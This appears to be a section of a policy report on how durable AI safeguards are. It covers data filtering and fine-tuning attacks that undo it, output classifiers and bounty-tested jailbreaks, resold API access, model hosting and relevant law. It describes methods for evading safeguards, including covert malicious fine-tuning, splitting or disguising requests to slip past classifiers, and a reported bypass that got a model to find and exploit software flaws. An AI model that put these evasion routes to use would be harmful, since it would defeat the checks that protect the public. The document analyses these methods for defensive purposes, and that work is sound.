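Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found document filtering even easier to undo. Training a filtered model with a billion weights on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, brought it level with an unfiltered one. They then added what they call suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The combination took 20 times as many tokens to undo and caused little loss of general ability.

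In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The largest model became noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability for less than $80.

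| Study | Largest model | Removed material | Sign of recovery | Retraining needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Hazardous biology | Answering questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 2.1 million tokens |
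| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting sequences | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering questions about hazardous biology requires specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the most effective learning rate for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues report using only one rate. The 305-million-token figure may therefore overstate how long filtering lasts against a careful attacker, and the 100,000-token figure may understate how much text it takes to restore useful knowledge.

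Filtering doesn't have to make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the model with word-level filtering learned this better than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### What developers have done

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks training data selection among the two most important techniques for open-weight models. It reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have looked into filtering but have not published the details of their methods and results. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one kind of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a biological model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants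 and other complex organisms.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, before releasing its weights. It took the material out of both the training data and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding material. The company said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

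Moonshot then tested how often models could exploit real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

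The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the released model matched Anthropic's model from June on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had done so before. Moonshot may still have met its aim of staying behind the best hosted models, but its model is not bad at hacking.

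### Facts and skills

A rare fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them usually can't infer it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked on hazardous biology but has worked poorly on toxic language in other studies. Toxic language requires no specialist knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any large collection of text.

Hacking seems to fall in between. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, notice what the programmer overlooked, write a program and try again when it fails. Ordinary programming teaches all of this. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking ability rose steadily with more training after the initial stage, and traced it to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Removing both left most of the ability intact, presumably because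 general coding practice had also taught it.

The Kimi result is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because Moonshot made the cuts late. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training. A developer who filtered from the start might get a larger drop. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, because offensive hacking and defensive security require much of the same knowledge.

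The protein models suggest that even one subject can contain both kinds of ability. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some virus families, the damage stayed largely within those families, as it would if the model had to learn each family separately. But when they fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter permitted, it recovered some of the missing ability, closing 63 per cent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations.

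### Falling costs

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. Someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. They report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each attack took that long, one costs about $170 at $5 per chip-hour. Maiwald and colleagues instead take the 17 hours to cover all four attacks, and estimate that one costs about $50.

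Either sum will shrink. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, and that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold. Together, these make the same result 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times cheaper each year. Over three years, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2³, or about 74. For a barrier to be worth $10,000 after three years, it must therefore cost

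$10,000 × 74 = $740,000

to overcome today. That is 3,700 times the $200 estimate. If only the chips improve, the factor is 1.4³, or about 2.7, and the barrier must cost $27,000 today.

Several of these inputs are uncertain. The estimate for algorithms is for training a model from scratch, and fine-tuning may not get cheaper at the same rate. Algorithms also tend to improve in jumps. The $200 figure is for a fairly small model and for test questions that are only a proxy for dangerous ability. The $10,000 threshold is arbitrary, and a cost that high might deter a hobbyist but not a group that can already pay for a laboratory.

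Model size could matter more than any of these. To get from $200 at 7 billion weights to $740,000 at 3 trillion, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the cost of undoing the filter would have to rise about 23-fold each time the model became ten times larger. The small models give a rough idea of whether that is realistic. The figures below assume that the computing per token grows in proportion to the number of weights:

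| Method | Rise in cost for a model ten times larger |
| --- | --- |
| Document filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | About 8-fold |
| Protein filtering (Maiwald and colleagues) | 14- to 30-fold |
| Document filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | Almost 60-fold |

Filtering might become a serious financial barrier in the very largest models, particularly with suppression. But this prediction extrapolates from models with at most 3 billion weights to one a thousand times larger, and nobody has tested it anywhere near that size.

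The cost of training an equivalent unfiltered model also limits the protection that filtering gives, because nobody would pay more than that to restore the missing knowledge. If training costs fall 4.2-fold each year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $32,000 in four years.

An attacker may spend more on training material than on computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good material to be the bottleneck, and point out that the hazardous-biology dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Faster chips won't make expert knowledge much cheaper, although better AI models might. For proteins, though, most of the relevant data is already public. And, as with uncensored models, one person can pay for the work and share the result with everyone.

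### The fourth prediction so far

The fourth prediction was that leaving knowledge out would hold up better against retraining than teaching the model to refuse. The evidence supports this for factual knowledge. Filtering outlasted circuit breaking in Deep Ignorance and RMU in Rathi and Radford's tests. Circuit breaking and RMU both try to suppress the knowledge itself, so they should be harder to undo than ordinary refusal training. The size of filtering's advantage is much less certain, since it ranged from 1.5 times to more than ten times for document filtering.

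The advantage was also predicted to shrink if the holder could easily supply the missing material, and it did when researchers put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Restoring the protein models took little effort, which also fits the prediction, because the sequences they lacked are easy to find.

The prediction remains untested for skills such as hacking. Moonshot's comparison shows how much ability the cuts removed, but not how much retraining would restore. A fair test would filter a large model's training data from the start, teach an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to refuse, and then retrain both on the same attack material.

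## Safeguards outside the model: servers, hosting sites and law

A developer can filter training data only before it trains a model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can add and repair safeguards for as long as people use the model, and users cannot switch them off.

### What a developer can do on its own servers

A request to a hosted model may meet several checks:

1. The developer decides who gets an account, and may ask for proof of identity or profession.
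2. A classifier, a smaller AI model trained to spot dangerous content, reads the request and can block it.
3. The main model may refuse because of its refusal training.
4. A classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.
5. The developer stores exchanges for a time and looks for patterns, such as one dangerous task spread over many innocent-looking requests.
6. It bans accounts that break its rules, and retrains the classifiers when somebody gets past them.

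Developers can also publish classifiers alongside open weights. AISI thinks this helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, although holders can switch the classifiers off.

Fine-tuning services are a weak point. A customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The developer can screen the examples and test the result, but several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues review succeeded through such services. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues used examples that each looked harmless, and the resulting copy of GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99 per cent of the time. Their method also got past filters on requests and answers. But the copy stayed on the developer's servers, so the developer could still delete it.

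Server-side safeguards meet some of the five durability conditions. A prompt that gets past a filter is easy to copy, but one repair stops every copy. The developer, rather than the user, monitors use, but it also earns money from that user, much like a factory supervisor who wants more output, so tests by outsiders matter. The classifiers respond to wording rather than to what the user will do with the answer, so they don't detect the danger directly. How much they inconvenience honest users depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

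### How well the filters hold

Anthropic's researchers have published detailed tests of such filters. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they took a random sample of prompts that hired attackers had written and tried them on differently protected versions of a model:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
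| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference against these attackers, but the two classifiers stopped nearly all the attacks it let through. Even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16 per cent of the prompts, presumably because many were too convoluted for it to interpret correctly.

Attackers later found ways to split up a request or disguise an answer so that neither classifier recognised it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. They offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A breach counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail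 an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| The same approach with a cheap first screening | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The improvement is less certain than the rates suggest. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four breaches, so finding only two could be luck. Experts outside the reward scheme also found ways to make the third system answer all eight questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

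The final version also used signals from inside the main model. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got the protected model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. When the system ran silently alongside Claude, it flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system. Some of the flagged requests may have deserved blocking, so the rate of false alarms may be lower still. But most people never ask about subjects close to these weapons, and a virologist would probably run into the filter far more often than the average user.

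An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 with one and 49 with the other. This loss is part of C in the inequality B > C + pF. It is much larger than the usual loss of a few per cent from stripping the refusals out of an open-weight model, though a cleverer disguise might lower the score less.

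### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered it and the user was notified. An honest user who gets a somewhat weaker answer has less reason to look for a way round the classifiers than one who gets no answer. Anthropic sold the same underlying model, named Mythos 5 and without the cybersecurity classifiers, to a small group of approved organisations that defend software.

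The switch to the weaker model happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05 per cent, because a session can contain many requests and the new filters covered far more subjects. Anthropic had deliberately made the filters overcautious so that it could release the model sooner.

Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

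Amazon researchers found a narrower bypass, a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded on 12 June, three days after the release, by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and general access resumed on 1 July.

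The repair also inconvenienced honest users, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A company under pressure to stop one bypass can easily recreate the annoyance that drove people to disable seat-belt interlocks. Anthropic later loosened its restrictions on biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August it announced that a retrained classifier had cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, which left the model unsuitable for professional drug development.

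Better classifiers can't entirely prevent misuse, because the same request can come from people with good or bad intentions. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom, and someone with worse intentions could ask for help with the same work. Anthropic plans to handle such cases by checking who the user is, which would make the account the weak point instead of the filter.

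### Resold access

Banning a user works only if the user can't come back under another name. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers don't allow their use in China. Such sellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that criminals also resell free trial credits at a fraction of the official price.

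Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network of resellers with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. When the company banned an account, a new one replaced it. The chance of getting caught, p, may be high in this trade, but the penalty, F, is only the cost of another account. That is a smaller penalty than pay-television pirates faced, since they had to make and post a new card.

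A reseller can get a customer past the checks on identity and location, but not past the classifiers, because any request that actually reaches Claude still goes through Anthropic's servers. Resale makes suspicious patterns harder to spot, since one account may carry requests from many unrelated customers, and one customer's requests may be spread across many accounts. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

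Buyers can't be sure what they are getting, either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They sent three of the resellers questions chosen to identify the model, and compared the answers with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed this identity check and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. These services were popular with researchers, and resellers that supply criminals may be better or worse.

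### What a blocked user can turn to

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its officials said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API [programming interface] resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The officials did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

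People can get around a hosted model's safeguard without removing it by using an open-weight model instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang succeeds in 20 per cent of its attacks without AI, 45 per cent with the best open-weight model and 60 per cent with an unfiltered hosted model. A perfect filter on the hosted model would reduce the gang's success rate to 45 per cent rather than 20, because the gang could switch to the open-weight model. Once an open-weight model allows a 60 per cent success rate, the filter no longer reduces the gang's success.

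The same reasoning applies to judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic tested several weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many could identify them too. Every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to rate jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", meaning how far they take a user beyond tools that are already available. The other criteria are how many tasks the method works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others can find the method. Evaluators have to reassess capability gain as open models improve, because a jailbreak that gives users a significant advantage now may give them none within a year.

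The gap is already short. Casper and colleagues estimated it at 6 to 12 months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Anthropic's June model in one set of hacking tests. Many attackers don't need a model that capable. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a hacker conference in November that criminals use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that they can start a new session after a refusal. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

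Filters on the strongest models can still help. Defenders can use the months before an open model catches up, and the British officials said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so many users rent them from companies that could install filters. But a small number of breaches is weak evidence that a filter is strong if attackers have an easier option.

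### What hosting sites do

Most people who use uncensored models get them from hosting sites, which could refuse to carry them. Hugging Face sometimes enforces its content rules. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive forum posts, but copies were already circulating. It doesn't remove models just because they don't refuse requests, and it lists thousands of uncensored ones. According to NPR, the International AI Safety Report suggests a narrower approach, in which sites limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes.

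A wider rule would be difficult to write. Every language model lacks refusals before its developer adds them, and researchers use many such models for ordinary work. A site's operators also can't know what people will do with a download. They can read the model's description, so a rule against advertising a model for crime is easier to apply, but an uploader can comply by deleting a sentence from that description.

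Taking these models down from one big site would still matter, since 20 accounts supplied more than four-fifths of the downloads Sokhansanj counted on Hugging Face. AISI expects halting downloads to slow a model's spread, though existing copies can't be recalled. Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, told NPR that he was already working to keep it available if sites took such models down.

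Something similar has happened with image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing them, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban quickly changed one company's behaviour, but people who had copies could upload them to another host.

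### What the law says about modified models

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban is part of the AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Apps have operators and usually take payment, so regulators have someone to pursue. The underlying models are harder to police. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material, and a person can run one at home without an app.

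The AI Act places few duties on anyone who removes a text model's refusals. Its duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop a model and put it on the market. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained their model on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with up to 305 million, or about 0.06 per cent as many. They would have needed about 600 times as many to reach the threshold.

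The threshold is mainly meant to spare businesses, such as a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, the paperwork required of a large developer, and it makes sense for that purpose. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger here, because someone can remove a safeguard in a few minutes that took months to build. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users.

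Section 1201, the US law against breaking copy protection, looks more promising at first, since it covers anyone who removes or deactivates a technical lock. The lock has to be one that "effectively controls access to a work", though, and the work has to have copyright protection. Applying that to refusal training runs into several problems:

- Whether copyright covers weights at all is unsettled, because a training process produces the numbers and no human author writes them.
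- Refusals don't control access to the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can already read and copy all of them.
- A dangerous answer doesn't exist until the model writes it, so it is hardly a work that the developer has locked away.
- Many open-weight models come with licences that allow modification, and the law applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority.

A US appeals court rejected a comparable claim in 2004. The printer maker Lexmark had used an authentication code to keep rival toner cartridges from working, but anyone who owned a printer could read its program from the printer's memory. The court compared the code to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

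Section 1201 would apply more clearly if a developer encrypted part of a published model, because decrypting a protected work is the law's standard example of circumvention. The developer would then have a legal claim against people who distribute the key, as the film industry did with DeCSS. Jailbreaking a hosted model doesn't obviously count as circumvention, since the user has logged in with permission. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that researchers had requested for testing AI models for harmful output. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not from section 1201.

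### Who decides what people may ask

Security researchers and the police have a lawful need for a model that doesn't refuse, and so do people who study tamper resistance, because they can't do so without removing safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that open models let outsiders study systems close to the best available. After the government restricted Fable 5, cybersecurity experts warned in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the restriction could backfire, because defenders and attackers need the same tools.

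Approved access, of the kind Anthropic offers for Mythos 5, meets part of this need, but it works best for established organisations. The developer decides who qualifies, and may exclude students, volunteers who maintain free software or researchers investigating the developer itself. These people can use an uncensored open-weight model without anyone's permission.

Weidmann told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever". Fable 5 provides some support for this worry. At launch, it limited help with developing advanced language models without telling users, which Anthropic estimated affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The restriction covered work that might compete with Anthropic's own, and because users could not see it, they could not object or go elsewhere. Anthropic then made the limits visible and apologised, telling Fortune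 (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

This is a good argument against hidden and self-interested limits, and for letting people outside the companies help set the rules. It is much weaker against a visible filter on weapons questions that flags one request in 2,000. Uncensored models also leave the decision to each person who has a copy, including those who intend to harm somebody else, rather than to the public.

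### The fifth and sixth predictions so far

The fifth prediction was that safeguards on servers would last longer, and that any one way past them would stop working sooner than an uncensored copy does. Fable 5 fits this well, since Amazon's technique worked in June and almost never worked by July, while an uncensored model downloaded in June still works. The case is unusual, however, because the finders reported the bypass and a government demanded action. Nobody knows how long a bypass lasts if its discoverer keeps quiet. The prediction also does not cover people whom a developer has banned, and resellers have made it easy for them to return.

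The sixth prediction, that law would influence sellers more than holders, is mostly untested. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general ban on distributing uncensored text models, and the ban on nudification apps is only days old. Civitai's retreat is the closest evidence and supports the prediction, although the pressure came from payment companies, not the law.

The resellers are a problem for the prediction that bans affect sellers more than holders. The developers' terms forbid their business, but many operate openly. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had closed, for unclear reasons. The prediction assumed that sellers have addresses, customers and something to lose. If they have only customers, a ban may affect them as little as it affects holders.
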